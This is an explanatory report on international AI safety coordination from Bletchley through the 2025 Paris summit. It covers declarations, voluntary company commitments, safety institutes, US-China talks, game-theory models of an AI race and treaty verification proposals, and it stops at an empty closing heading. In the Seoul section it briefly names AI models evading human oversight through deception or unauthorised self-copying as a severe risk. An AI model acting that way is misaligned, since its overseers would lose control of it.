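# The 2025 retreat from multilateral AI safety commitments and what it shows about international coordination

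## What governments and companies had agreed by the end of 2024

In 2025 several governments that had led international work on AI safety, the effort to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, stepped back from it. France hosted an AI summit in Paris that February and shifted the emphasis from risk to investment and access. The United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign the summit's declaration. Within months both had dropped "safety" from the names of their public institutes for testing AI models. American officials later told the United Nations that they rejected global governance of AI, meaning rules or oversight by international bodies.

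Some people think international agreement on AI safety is too unlikely or too slow to be the first thing safety efforts rely on, a view that can be called coordination skepticism. They cite the events of 2025 as vindication. Others attribute the retreat to the governments then in office, or to a change in how dangerous leaders thought AI was. Assessing any of these interpretations requires knowing what the governments had promised before they stepped back, and how far those promises had bound them.

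A declaration is a statement of shared beliefs and intentions, and a government that ignores one risks little beyond embarrassment. A voluntary commitment is a promise to do something specific, perhaps by a set date, but no court or agency can enforce it. A binding limit is an obligation that restricts what a state or its companies may build or deploy.

Before 2025, no international agreement placed a binding limit on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the time. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of proposals for an AI treaty, observed that many existing initiatives rest on voluntary commitments or broad principles. The Council of Europe produced a convention in 2024, but it deals with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Firmer rules came from domestic or European law. The European Union's AI Act has a special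 class for models trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations, or calculations. President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report to the government on models above 10^26, but the reporting requirement did not restrict what they could build.

### Bletchley, November 2023

The AI summit series began at Bletchley Park, England, on 1 and 2 November 2023. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed to a common text, the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). New Zealand added its name a year later.

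The signatories accepted that the most capable models had the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". They named cybersecurity and biotechnology as areas of special concern. They also distinguished deliberate misuse from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", meaning systems that do not do what their makers want. The summit's main achievement was probably getting the United States and China to sign the same statement about losing control of AI.

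The declaration's passages on action are much weaker. Governments "resolve" to cooperate and "encourage" developers to be open about how they plan to measure and reduce dangerous capabilities. Their agenda has two parts: a shared scientific understanding of the risks, and "respective risk-based policies" that might differ from country to country. The declaration has no risk threshold, inspections or penalties, and a government could sign it without changing any laws. Its only dated commitment is a promise to meet again in 2024.

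On the second day, a smaller group of ten countries and the European Union, without China, met with AI companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Their conclusions, in the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), were more practical. Governments would ensure that outsiders tested frontier models before and after release, and would "plan to" share results with one another. The document was an unsigned chair's summary, but testing before release required companies to give outsiders access to unfinished products. Four major developers agreed to do so. Britain had no legal power to enforce this. By late April 2024, three of the four had still not given British testers access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024).

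### The first two safety institutes

Those testers worked for the AI Safety Institute (AISI, since February 2025 the AI Security Institute), which Britain had launched at the summit. It grew out of a government taskforce with an initial £100 million. The UK government's founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), gave it three jobs: evaluating advanced models, doing safety research and passing information between governments, companies and the public. The paper also said that the institute "is not a regulator", would not certify any system as safe and would "not hold responsibility for any release decisions". Its evaluations depended on access to models, which companies had only pledged to provide.

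It also housed the secretariat for an international report on the science of AI risk, which the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio led. Governments at Bletchley had commissioned the report on the understanding that it would make no policy recommendations.

The American institute came out of the same week. In its founding announcement, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *At the Direction of President Biden* (2023), officials placed it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology, an agency that writes technical standards. Its tasks were to help develop standards for testing models and labelling AI-generated content, and to give researchers places to run tests. The announcement includes no power to demand a model or stop a release, and no budget. A year later the U.S. Department of Commerce could point to a working staff and a consortium of about 280 members. (The Trump administration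 renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI, in June 2025.)

The AI safety institutes required more money and skilled people than any other step governments took in this period. Each was also a national body, created by a single government that could reshape it without asking anyone abroad.

### Seoul, May 2024

Britain and South Korea hosted the second summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. The Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) contains the summit's three government texts. Leaders of ten countries and the European Union agreed to the Seoul Declaration and an annex on cooperation in safety science. The next day, ministers from 27 countries and the European Union agreed to a longer statement. China is on neither list, nor are Brazil and Ireland, which had signed at Bletchley. Mexico and New Zealand were new.

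The ministers described the danger more precisely than anyone had at Bletchley. They counted a risk as severe if a model could meaningfully help non-state actors obtain or use chemical or biological weapons, or if it could evade human oversight, for instance through deception or by copying and adapting itself without permission. They planned to identify thresholds at which such risks would become severe without safeguards, "with the ambition of developing proposals" before the next summit, in France. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* accurately described this as the first time countries had agreed to develop shared risk thresholds, but the countries had not yet set any thresholds or agreed on what would happen when a model crossed one.

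The companies went further. Sixteen of them accepted the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, among them Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI from the United States, Mistral AI from France, Samsung and Naver from South Korea, Zhipu.ai from China, and two organisations from the United Arab Emirates. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute later put the number at 20. The full text, which is in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), part of an online archive of AI governance documents, calls the commitments "voluntary" in its opening lines. Each company undertook to:

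- assess the risks of its frontier models before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training;
- set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless the company reduced it, and explain how it had chosen them;
- describe how it would keep risks below the thresholds, and what it would do if a model reached them;
- "in the extreme", not develop or deploy a model at all if no safeguard could keep the risk below the threshold;
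- publish a safety framework covering severe risks by the time of the French summit, which took place in February 2025.

The fourth of these is the nearest thing to a limit in any international text on frontier AI from 2023 or 2024, because it describes a situation in which a company would have to stop. But each company chose its own threshold, ran its own assessment and judged whether its own safeguards were enough. It would take advice from its home government and outside evaluators only "as appropriate". It could withhold details from the public if disclosure would reveal more sensitive commercial information than the benefit justified, and it could change its approach if it published the reasons. A company that set its thresholds high could therefore keep to every term without ever coming near a halt, and the only work it was certain to have to do was to write and publish a document.

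Publication still had some value. Ben Garfinkel, director of the Centre for the Governance of AI, expected the commitments to help the public judge whether a company was doing enough, according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). Critics and legislators can hold a company to a written threshold. In the same press release, Bengio welcomed the promise to halt dangerous models but added that it would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures". So the people who praised the commitments in May 2024 already saw them as a first step. How well the companies kept them became clear only from the Paris summit onward.

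### The network of institutes

The annex to the Seoul Declaration also led to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which first met in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. Its members were Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China was not a member. CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) recounts that Germany and Italy had signed the annex but did not join at this stage, and that Kenya became the tenth member.

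*The International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Government of Canada, 2024), the members' mission statement, sets out four areas of work: research, common practices for testing, shared ways of interpreting test results, and the inclusion of countries at every level of development. Nearly every undertaking begins with "we plan" or "we intend", and most include "as appropriate" or "where appropriate". *UK, US, EU Authorities Gather in San Francisco to Discuss AI Safety* (Jackson, 2024) reported that the network's launch came with more than $11 million for research into AI-generated content.

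The treaty that Scholefield and colleagues proposed a few months later describes the powers such a network would need to restrain developers. Developers whose models exceeded a set amount of training compute would have to submit to audits of their models, security and management, and an international network of safety institutes could order a pause if the risks were unacceptable. The members who met in San Francisco had no such authority, even over companies in their own countries.

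### Washington and Beijing

China was not party to the Seoul texts or the network, and it dealt with the United States on AI risk mainly through bilateral meetings. These began two weeks after Bletchley, when Biden met President Xi Jinping at Woodside, California. The two leaders "affirmed the need" to address the risks of advanced AI through government talks, according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023). Analysts at the Carnegie Endowment (2023) called this "a modest deliverable" and found the Chinese account vaguer than the American one. Senator Edward Markey, who wanted legislation on AI in weapons whatever the two countries agreed, said nothing Xi told Biden would be "binding on the next two presidents" (The Washington Times, 2023).

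The United States and China held talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, a week before the Seoul summit. The American delegation came from the White House and the Departments of State and Commerce, and the Chinese delegation from five government bodies and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) says they "exchanged perspectives" on AI safety and mentions no agreement. *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites 'misuse' of AI by China* (Keaten and Chan, 2024) reports that the Americans complained about China's misuse of AI and the Chinese about American "restrictions and pressure". Those restrictions, which Washington had imposed alone and which had legal force, included export controls on advanced chips and curbs on American investment in Chinese AI. A planned second round of talks did not go ahead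 as scheduled after Donald Trump returned to office, according to Fudan University's *Prospects for the AI agenda at the 2026 China-US summit in Beijing* (2026).

On 16 November 2024, in Lima, Presidents Biden and Xi "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden’s Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs lists the same sentence under common understandings in *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024). The ministry's main account, *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024), also includes the nuclear sentence but omits two others that the White House reported, on addressing the risks of AI systems and on prudence in military AI.

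The Lima pledge restated existing US policy. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France had promised to keep humans in control of "all actions critical to informing and executing" nuclear decisions, according to the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. That wording also covers the information that reaches a president, which the Lima pledge does not mention. In May 2024 a US official publicly asked China and Russia to match the promise, The Japan Times (2024) reported. China's agreement in Lima was therefore a diplomatic gain. It was the first time China had made such a statement, according to New Hampshire Public Radio's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI and nuclear* (2024).

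Human control of nuclear weapons was also easy to concede. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, had called it "a low bar to clear" in Keaten (2024), *Top US and Chinese officials begin talks on AI in Geneva*. Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said that neither country had been about to give AI control of its nuclear weapons, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Biden, Xi agree they won’t give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024). The nuclear powers have not agreed on definitions, and as of July 2026 the Arms Control Association knew of no active discussions among them on how to enforce the principle. The principle has nonetheless outlasted the Biden administration, and the Trump administration restated the American version in May 2026.

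| Step | Binding? | Who could enforce it | What it cost the signatory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration (November 2023) | No, a declaration | No one | Attendance at further meetings |
| Bletchley testing plan (November 2023) | No, a chair's summary | No one | Early access to models, which three of four developers had not given by April 2024 |
| UK and US safety institutes (November 2023) | No, national bodies without regulatory powers | No one; access to models was voluntary | Public money and staff |
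| US-China talks in Geneva (May 2024) | No agreement reached | No one | Officials' time |
| Seoul Declaration and ministerial statement (May 2024) | No, declarations | No one | Work on proposals for thresholds |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments (May 2024) | No, a voluntary commitment | Each company judged itself | A published framework; a halt only beyond the company's own threshold |
| Network of safety institutes (November 2024) | No, a statement of intent | No one | Staff time and some research money |
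| Biden-Xi nuclear statement (November 2024) | No, a declaration | No one | Nothing new for the United States; a first public pledge for China |

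## The argument that AI coordination is too hard to pursue first, and what it predicted

Before 2025, some writers on AI already doubted that governments would ever accept binding limits on the technology. People often confuse several forms of this skepticism. One skeptic may think an effective agreement is impossible. Another may think it is possible but expect it to come after the most dangerous systems do. A third may expect chances for agreement but want governments to work on something else first. A government that accepts the first view has no reason to employ AI diplomats, while one that accepts the third should keep some ready.

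### Impossible, too late, or not yet

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, came close to the first claim in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, where he called the hope for a safety treaty "fanciful". His reason was breakout, the arms-control term for a country abandoning an agreement and building the banned weapon before others can respond. Aschenbrenner expected AI systems to take over AI research and improve very quickly. A country a few months ahead might then reach superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability at nearly every mental task, and keep its lead permanently. Every government would fear that another might do this, so any arms-control arrangement would be "extremely unstable". He also doubted that fear would lead governments to cooperate, because a government that took superintelligence seriously enough to fear it would also see that economic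 and military dominance depended on it.

Hunter Ash put the point more bluntly in 2026, calling a treaty "near-impossible to enforce" and writing that "there is no pause button". *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an online essay, quotes this passage to dispute it. In Ash's view, nuclear deterrence is a poor guide because the loser of an AI race could not build its own system in time to retaliate.

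Tan gave the argument a mathematical form in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025). In the model, two players race to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most human mental work, and its value fluctuates over time. Each player must decide whether to move before the other and whether deployment is worth the risk at all. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) explains that the expected loss from a catastrophe doesn't affect the first decision, because it falls on both players whoever wins and so gives neither a reason to let the other go first. It does affect the second. If the loss is large enough, there is a range of values, which Tan calls the suicide region, where both players race even though each expects to end up worse off.

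Tan concluded that voluntary pauses would probably fail because they don't change the payoffs. This claim is narrower than Ash's and doesn't rule out measures that do change them, such as making developers liable for the damage they cause.

The claim that agreement will come too late rests mainly on how long earlier agreements took. In *The Tragedy of Productivity*, a working paper first posted in December 2025, Dasdan (2026) notes that armies first used chemical weapons on a large scale in 1915. Governments banned their use in 1925 and agreed to a comprehensive convention only in 1993. The Non-Proliferation Treaty came in 1968, 23 years after Hiroshima. In both cases governments had seen the weapons used before they agreed. Dasdan argues that rules for the most powerful AI would have to be in place before anyone deployed it, and that the time between credible warning signs and deployment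 may be much shorter than those intervals. Dasdan labels this a conjecture, and surveys of when researchers expect human-level AI do not test it, because they do not measure how much warning governments will get.

Supporters of a treaty often share this worry but draw the opposite conclusion. The notes to *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* advise against waiting for more evidence, because the situation may not become much clearer "before it's too late". If time is short, a slow process can be a reason to begin at once or to rely on something faster, and the history of arms control does not settle which.

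*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) makes the fullest case for doing other work first. Dean Ball, then a research fellow at the Mercatus Center, granted that AI might one day need global oversight but wrote that "there is currently no path to achieving it". He pointed to the long struggle between the United States and China and the weakening of international institutions of all kinds. Even if relations improved, he argued, countries would still have a right to decide how they use a general-purpose technology, and policing even very wide limits might require surveillance of AI use everywhere. He was not sure that a durable global regime was possible at all.

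He wanted the United States to put its effort into domestic institutions. Under his proposal, a government commission would license several private bodies to set safety standards and audit AI developers once a year. Joining would be voluntary, and developers that joined would be protected from lawsuits over harm that users caused by misusing their models. If a private body proved negligent, the commission could revoke its license, and every company it had certified would lose that protection.

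Ball expected "narrow windows of opportunity" for diplomacy later, and thought the United States would be more likely to seize them if it already had working rules that other countries could adopt. However, the institutions he proposed would mostly check American companies for misuse risks. They would be useful in negotiating common standards, but would do little to show Washington what was happening in a Chinese data center.

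Ball's paper came out two months after the Paris summit but did not mention it. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, did cite a 2025 event, a commercial announcement, when it argued against a moratorium on superintelligence. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reports that the head of the Chinese company Alibaba had announced a path to superintelligence with more than $53 billion in investment, and that the institute used this to warn that stopping would "hand an enormous advantage to China". This is an objection to the United States stopping alone, and supporters of a treaty would agree with it.

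Whether 2025 vindicated the skeptics therefore depends on how well their reasoning fits what governments did. Aschenbrenner's argument was about agreements that would stop a country from building superintelligence. Under that argument, a government has no particular reason to refuse a nonbinding declaration, since it can sign one and keep racing.

### Why AI may be harder to control than weapons

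Dasdan compared AI with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons on eight counts and judged coordination harder for AI on most of them. Chemical and biological weapons were unreliable, armies had conventional substitutes for them, and a strong taboo discouraged states from owning them. Nuclear weapons are far more valuable, but they require rare materials and large plants that inspectors can examine. AI has no close substitute, and leading in it brings prestige. Developers may be able to hide the training of a model, and they can copy the finished model instantly.

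Dasdan thinks the biggest obstacle is that military and economic AI are the same technology. Two superpowers that agreed to stop competing militarily would still have commercial reasons to keep advancing AI, and companies that agreed to slow down would face pressure from their countries' armed forces. A country that limited military AI would also give up much of AI's economic benefit.

Dasdan presents these as one author's judgments. The comparison also includes some facts that favor control. Training a frontier model takes specialized chips and large data centers, which outsiders can partly observe, and only a few organizations can afford it. Weak verification also does not always prevent a treaty. States agreed to the Biological Weapons Convention without any system for checking compliance, although this has made it less effective.

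Dasdan uses the war in Ukraine to illustrate how competition overwhelms restraint. After years of international discussion about weapons governance, Ukraine produced about 2.2 million drones in 2024, and forecasts for 2025 exceeded 4.5 million. But Dasdan acknowledges that Russia and Ukraine had no agreement on drones to break. The case shows what countries do in a war for survival, a harsher setting than the one in which Washington and Beijing have been making decisions about AI.

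### Two games

Much of the dispute is about what a country would do if it were confident that its rival was holding back. Suppose two countries each choose whether to restrain their AI development or race. If both restrain, each gets a payoff of 4. If both race, each gets 2. A country that restrains while the other races gets 0. What kind of game they are in depends on the payoff for racing while the other restrains.

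| Payoff to one country | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| It restrains | 4 | 0 |
| It races | 5 in a prisoner's dilemma, 3 in an assurance game | 2 |

If a country gets 5 from racing alone, it should race whatever its rival does. It gets 5 rather than 4 if the rival holds back, and 2 rather than 0 if the rival races. The rival reasons the same way, so both race and get 2, although both could have had 4. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and trust does not solve it, because a country certain that its rival would hold back would still do better by racing.

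If racing alone yields 3, a country should restrain itself when it expects the other side to do the same, since 4 is more than 3, but it should still race when it expects a race. Game theorists call this an assurance game or trust dilemma, and the right choice depends on how likely the other side is to show restraint. If that chance is *p*, restraint yields 4*p* on average, while racing yields 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Restraint is better when 4*p* is greater than 2 + *p*, which means *p* is above 2/3.

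Imperfect inspections can therefore do a lot in an assurance game, because they only have to raise each side's confidence above two-thirds. That threshold falls as a mutual race looks worse. If both sides expected a payoff of 1 from racing together instead of 2, it would fall to one-half.

In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, inspections alone achieve nothing, because a country that knows its rival is holding back still wants to race. The payoffs have to change. A sanction that took 2 points from a lone racer would cut its payoff from 5 to 3 and turn the dilemma into an assurance game. Skeptics who stress that no world authority can punish a superpower are in effect doubting that anyone could impose such a sanction.

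### Which game the United States and China are in

Aschenbrenner and Ash describe something close to a prisoner's dilemma, in which the winner takes everything, so a country should race even if its rival stops. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues from the same premises that states face a different game. A state that cared most about its own survival would prefer that nobody built superintelligence, and would race only if it expected others to, for three reasons. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, rival nuclear powers would have grounds to attack the project before it succeeded. A system able to defeat a superpower's armed forces would be equally dangerous to its makers if they lost control of it. If they kept control, whoever held it could escape democratic checks at home.

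Katzke and Futerman's own example has a much wider gap between mutual cooperation and mutual defection than the one above. Each side gets 10 if both cooperate and 1 if neither does. Taking the payoffs in the order their text implies, a country that defects alone gets 2 and one that cooperates alone gets 0. Cooperating is then the better choice whenever the chance that the other side cooperates is above one in nine. The numbers are only illustrative, but they show why Katzke and Futerman thought verification "could be far from perfect".

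*The Manhattan Trap* also describes how a sensible government could end up racing. Suppose Washington saw a 10 percent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, and a 20 percent chance that China would build one if America did not, with consequences just as bad for the United States. It would then choose to build. That choice depends on the estimate of China's behavior, which an agreement with inspections could change. The argument assumes that leaders understand the dangers and weigh them rationally, which the paper does not try to show.

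*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND Corporation study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), models the race as either a prisoner's dilemma or a coordination game, depending on how much damage the countries expect from speeding up. In the model, a country that speeds up alone improves its chance of reaching AGI first, but any country that speeds up exposes both to a shared risk. If coming first is worth 10, coming second is worth 2, and speeding up alone raises a country's chance of winning from 50 to 80 percent, the gain from doing so is 0.3 × 8, or 2.4. The countries are then in a prisoner's dilemma if they put the expected damage below 2.4, and in a coordination game of the assurance type if they put it higher.

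In this model, a mutual race remains stable however large the danger is, because once one country has sped up, both already face the shared risk and the other gains nothing by holding back. Fear makes cooperation possible, but Abraham and colleagues concluded that Washington and Beijing would also need a *shared* assessment of the risk and some way to coordinate.

They then let the game run over many rounds, with AGI possible in any of them. Cooperation is easier to sustain when AGI is unlikely to arrive in the next round, because a country that cheats has more to lose from retaliation. This supports part of the skeptics' case about timing. If leaders think AGI is months away, the promise of future cooperation will do less to deter them from cheating.

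Roussel and colleagues went further than the RAND team and found conditions in which fear of catastrophe alone could be enough to prevent a race. They assumed that racing carries a 15 percent chance of catastrophe and varied how bad leaders think a catastrophe would be. If leaders expect little harm, both countries race, especially when they are almost level. If leaders expect more harm, the countries may enter an assurance game, or the country ahead may prefer to pause while the one behind gambles on catching up. If the expected harm is great enough, each country would rather pause whatever the other does.

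Roussel and colleagues believe that perceptions are moving in this direction, but much of their evidence comes from open letters and opinion polls. In a 2023 poll, for example, 43 percent of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI could cause human extinction. Such polls show what leaders may hear from voters, but they are weaker evidence of how leaders themselves weigh the danger against the potential gains.

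Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, likewise found that adding catastrophic risks to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation. Dasdan thinks a prisoner's dilemma is plausible but leaves the question open. So the models differ little in their logic, and their results depend on how much leaders expect to gain by winning and how much they fear the shared danger, neither of which anyone has measured.

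### The case for a treaty

People who draft AI treaties tend to concede that the politics are bad and argue that the technical problems are manageable. The most detailed text comes from Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley whose researchers think that AI on its present course will probably cause human extinction. Under their draft the United States and China would lead a coalition with these rules:

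- nobody may train a model with more than 10^24 calculations;
- training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 need approval and monitoring;
- any cluster larger than 16 top-end chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, must be in a monitored facility;
- members restrict research that would lead toward superintelligence or make violations harder to detect;
- members answer violations with sanctions at first, and if necessary act to disrupt the project.

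No government had come close to accepting binding limits this strict. The upper threshold is a tenth of the level at which the European Union's AI Act puts a model in its special class. It would have prohibited training DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, which were both already public when Scher and colleagues wrote.

They think the rules are enforceable because frontier AI depends on thousands of expensive, specialized chips from a few suppliers. Governments could count existing chips, track new ones from the factory and send inspectors to data centers. Probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people can do the restricted research, few enough for interviews and whistleblower programs to cover.

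Breakout remains a problem for this plan because countries would keep their chips, so one that left the agreement might be able to move toward superintelligence quickly. Scher and colleagues considered dismantling the chips and the factories that make them, which might mean a decade or more of rebuilding for any country that broke out. They decided against it to preserve safe uses of AI, and relied on early detection and other members' readiness to intervene. Aschenbrenner's objection therefore still applies to their draft, but its strength now depends on how many months of warning the members would have.

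Delay weakens the plan. Better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of ability to about a third each year, so inspectors would have to watch ever smaller clusters. Scher and colleagues wrote in late 2025 that their agreement would work technically "if implemented today", but that the political will for it did not exist.

Scher and Thiergart (2024) covered inspections in more detail in an earlier MIRI study, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. They judged in November 2024 that verification was "likely feasible", even at short notice, if governments wanted it and admitted inspectors. Counting chips and installing cameras in data centers could begin immediately. Proving that nobody is using the chips for a large training run is harder, because a cheater could spread the work over many small sites. One remedy would be to limit the connections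 between groups of chips. A group of 128 could have fast internal links but only a slow outside connection, fast enough to answer users' questions but too slow to help train a large model.

Most of the other methods in the study needed years of research before they could be used. Arguably, Scher and Thiergart showed how inspectors could check an agreement between willing governments, but skeptics doubt that governments are willing.

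Inspections also create a political problem. Katzke and Futerman drew on work by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who found that arms control often fails because monitoring good enough to reassure a rival also exposes military secrets. Katzke and Futerman accepted that this would probably defeat an agreement on AI in general, since civilian and military uses are so hard to separate. But they thought a superintelligence project would stand out, because it would need the very largest data centers, which governments could keep apart from military computing. Dasdan's analysis suggests that such projects would be harder to single out, because the companies that train the largest models also sell them to businesses and the public. A limit on the most dangerous projects could therefore be a limit on an important industry.

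The dispute over what should come first is fairly narrow. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) wanted governments to build an "Off Switch", meaning the laws, institutions and technical means to stop dangerous AI development if leaders later decided to. They did not expect an early halt and, like Ball, wanted to prepare for a later opportunity. Ball would develop audits and standards at home, while Barnett and Scher would track chips and work on verification, some of which a country can also do alone. A government with enough money and staff could do both.

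Skepticism about coordination may also be self-fulfilling. *Against Aschenbrenner*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that describing AI as a contest for national survival makes such a contest more likely. It relies on the scholar Nathan Sears, who argued that efforts to eliminate several existential threats in the 20th century failed because national-security thinking prevailed over concern for humanity as a whole. In an assurance game, officials who hear that the other side will never hold back lower their estimate of *p*, and once it falls below the threshold, racing becomes the sensible choice. In a prisoner's dilemma, the same message would change nothing because they would race anyway.

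### What each explanation predicts

Two of the three explanations for the 2025 retreat rely on these arguments. According to the structural explanation, lasting features such as rivalry, the temptation to defect and weak verification caused the retreat. Dasdan's paper makes the clearest predictions of this kind: voluntary pauses will fail or collapse quickly, safety commitments will erode, and the race will intensify as AI approaches human ability. The paper first appeared in December 2025, too late to forecast the retreat, but its predictions can be tested against later events. Dasdan also names results that would count against the analysis, including a verifiable voluntary pause of at least a year by the major developers.

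The threat-driven reading follows from the models in Abraham et al. and Roussel et al. If perceived danger determines which game the countries are playing, cooperation should rise and fall with leaders' fear, whichever party is in power.

The political-cycle reading explains the retreat without a model of the AI race. It attributes the retreat to the beliefs and interests of particular governments, above all the one that took office in Washington in January 2025, and implies that their successors could reverse it. Nobody can test this central prediction for the United States until the next president takes office in January 2029. But if a president changed course on AI within a single term, that would be some evidence against this reading.

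All three readings are consistent with new declarations and talks, which require little of governments. The structural and threat-driven readings differ most on whether frightened leaders would accept binding limits and inspections or conclude, as Aschenbrenner did, that the stakes were too high to trust a rival.

| Question | Structural reading | Political-cycle reading | Threat-driven reading |
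|---|---|---|---|
| Why did governments retreat in 2025? | Rivalry, incentives to defect and weak verification | The priorities of the governments in office | Leaders saw less danger in AI, or more to gain from it |
| What follows if alarm rises and the same governments stay in office? | More talks and statements, but no verified binding limits | Little change | The same leaders return to cooperation and consider stricter measures |
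| What follows if governments change and alarm does not? | Little change | New governments restore support for safety agreements and institutes | Little change |
| What happens to companies' voluntary commitments? | They erode as competition intensifies | They depend on what the government of the day asks for | They grow stronger after alarming events and weaken as alarm fades |
| What happens between the United States and China? | Each suspects the other of planning to break out, and talks stop short of inspections | Progress depends on who governs in Washington and Beijing | Progress comes when both leaderships fear the same danger |
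| What would count against it? | A verified pause of a year or more by major developers, or a global cap that governments enforce | A government that reverses itself, or a new one that keeps its predecessor's policy | Greater alarm without more cooperation, or more cooperation without greater alarm |

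## The Paris summit of February 2025

President Emmanuel Macron of France and Prime Minister Narendra Modi of India chaired the third AI summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, three weeks after Donald Trump returned to office. The summit's turn away from safety had begun months earlier, when the French government chose a different agenda, so it did not originate with the new American administration.

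### The hosts' agenda

In July 2024, four months before the American election, analysts at the Carnegie Endowment wrote that France had already "deprioritized" the misuse and loss of control of frontier AI in favor of its own ideas about AI governance. France also renamed the event from "AI Safety Summit" to "AI Action Summit". Anne Bouverot, Macron's special envoy on AI, explained that the word safety "has a tendency to focus on the risks", according to Tech Policy Press' *From Safety to Action*. Shortly before the summit, The News International's *Experts warn of AI loss of control, urge regulation* reported that Bouverot wanted time for the opportunities as well.

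The French Foreign Ministry's *AI Action Summit* lists three objectives: wide access to "independent, safe and reliable AI", a smaller environmental footprint, and effective and inclusive global governance. The Council of the European Union's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025) gives the program's five themes as AI for public interest, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. Safety, which had been the whole subject at Bletchley, came under the trust theme in Paris.

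France had a reasonable case for a broader meeting. Britain had capped attendance at Bletchley at 100 people from about 30 countries, most of them advanced in AI, while France brought in more than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries. Many of those countries had no frontier developers to regulate and had more immediate worries about jobs and access to AI. The larger guest list made consensus much harder, according to *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, but it helped France attract interest and investment in its AI industry.

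Macron announced €109 billion of private investment in French AI, from French and foreign companies, mostly for data centers. Between €30 billion and €50 billion was to come from the United Arab Emirates and another €20 billion from Brookfield, a Canadian investment firm. In his speech to investors, *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron* (2025), he said France had 35 sites ready for data centers and surplus nuclear power, having exported 90 terawatt-hours of electricity the year before. He contrasted Trump's "drill, baby, drill" with France's "plug, baby, plug". He said "Let's rush" and promised to simplify regulation and to approve data centers the way France had rebuilt Notre-Dame cathedral, with a fixed deadline, streamlined procedures and one person in charge.

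The next day Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, announced a €200 billion initiative. More than 60 companies and investors had pledged about €150 billion of this, and the Commission added €50 billion. Part of the money would build four "gigafactories" for training "the most complex, very large, AI models", according to *Paris AI summit signals pivot from safety to adoption*, by the law firm Pinsent Masons, whose lawyers attended. Governments at Bletchley had worried most about the most capable models, and the European Union was now raising money to train very large ones.

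### The safety report

On 29 January, less than two weeks before the summit, Yoshua Bengio and nearly 100 other experts published the first International AI Safety Report, the scientific review that governments had commissioned at Bletchley. It covered how general-purpose AI might contribute to catastrophic misuse or escape human control. According to Wildeford's *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit*, the report described methods for managing these risks as nascent but capable of improvement.

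The summit gave the report little attention. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI policy researcher who was there, recalled in RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* that the organizers had put discussion of it in "a back room". At short notice, participating organizations arranged presentations in hotels around the city on new security threats and on companies' safety frameworks. Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit* also describes a side event for the report while corporate executives had the most prominent roles. It says Bouverot dismissed existential risks (threats to humanity's survival) as "science fiction".

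Both of these accounts come from critics, but a calmer account from CSIS agrees on the main point. CSIS found lively debate about loss of control among the roughly 100 side events, but very little discussion of it in the leaders' speeches. Many companies had published the safety frameworks they promised in Seoul, yet none presented its framework on the summit stage, where they showed new products instead.

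### What the declaration covers

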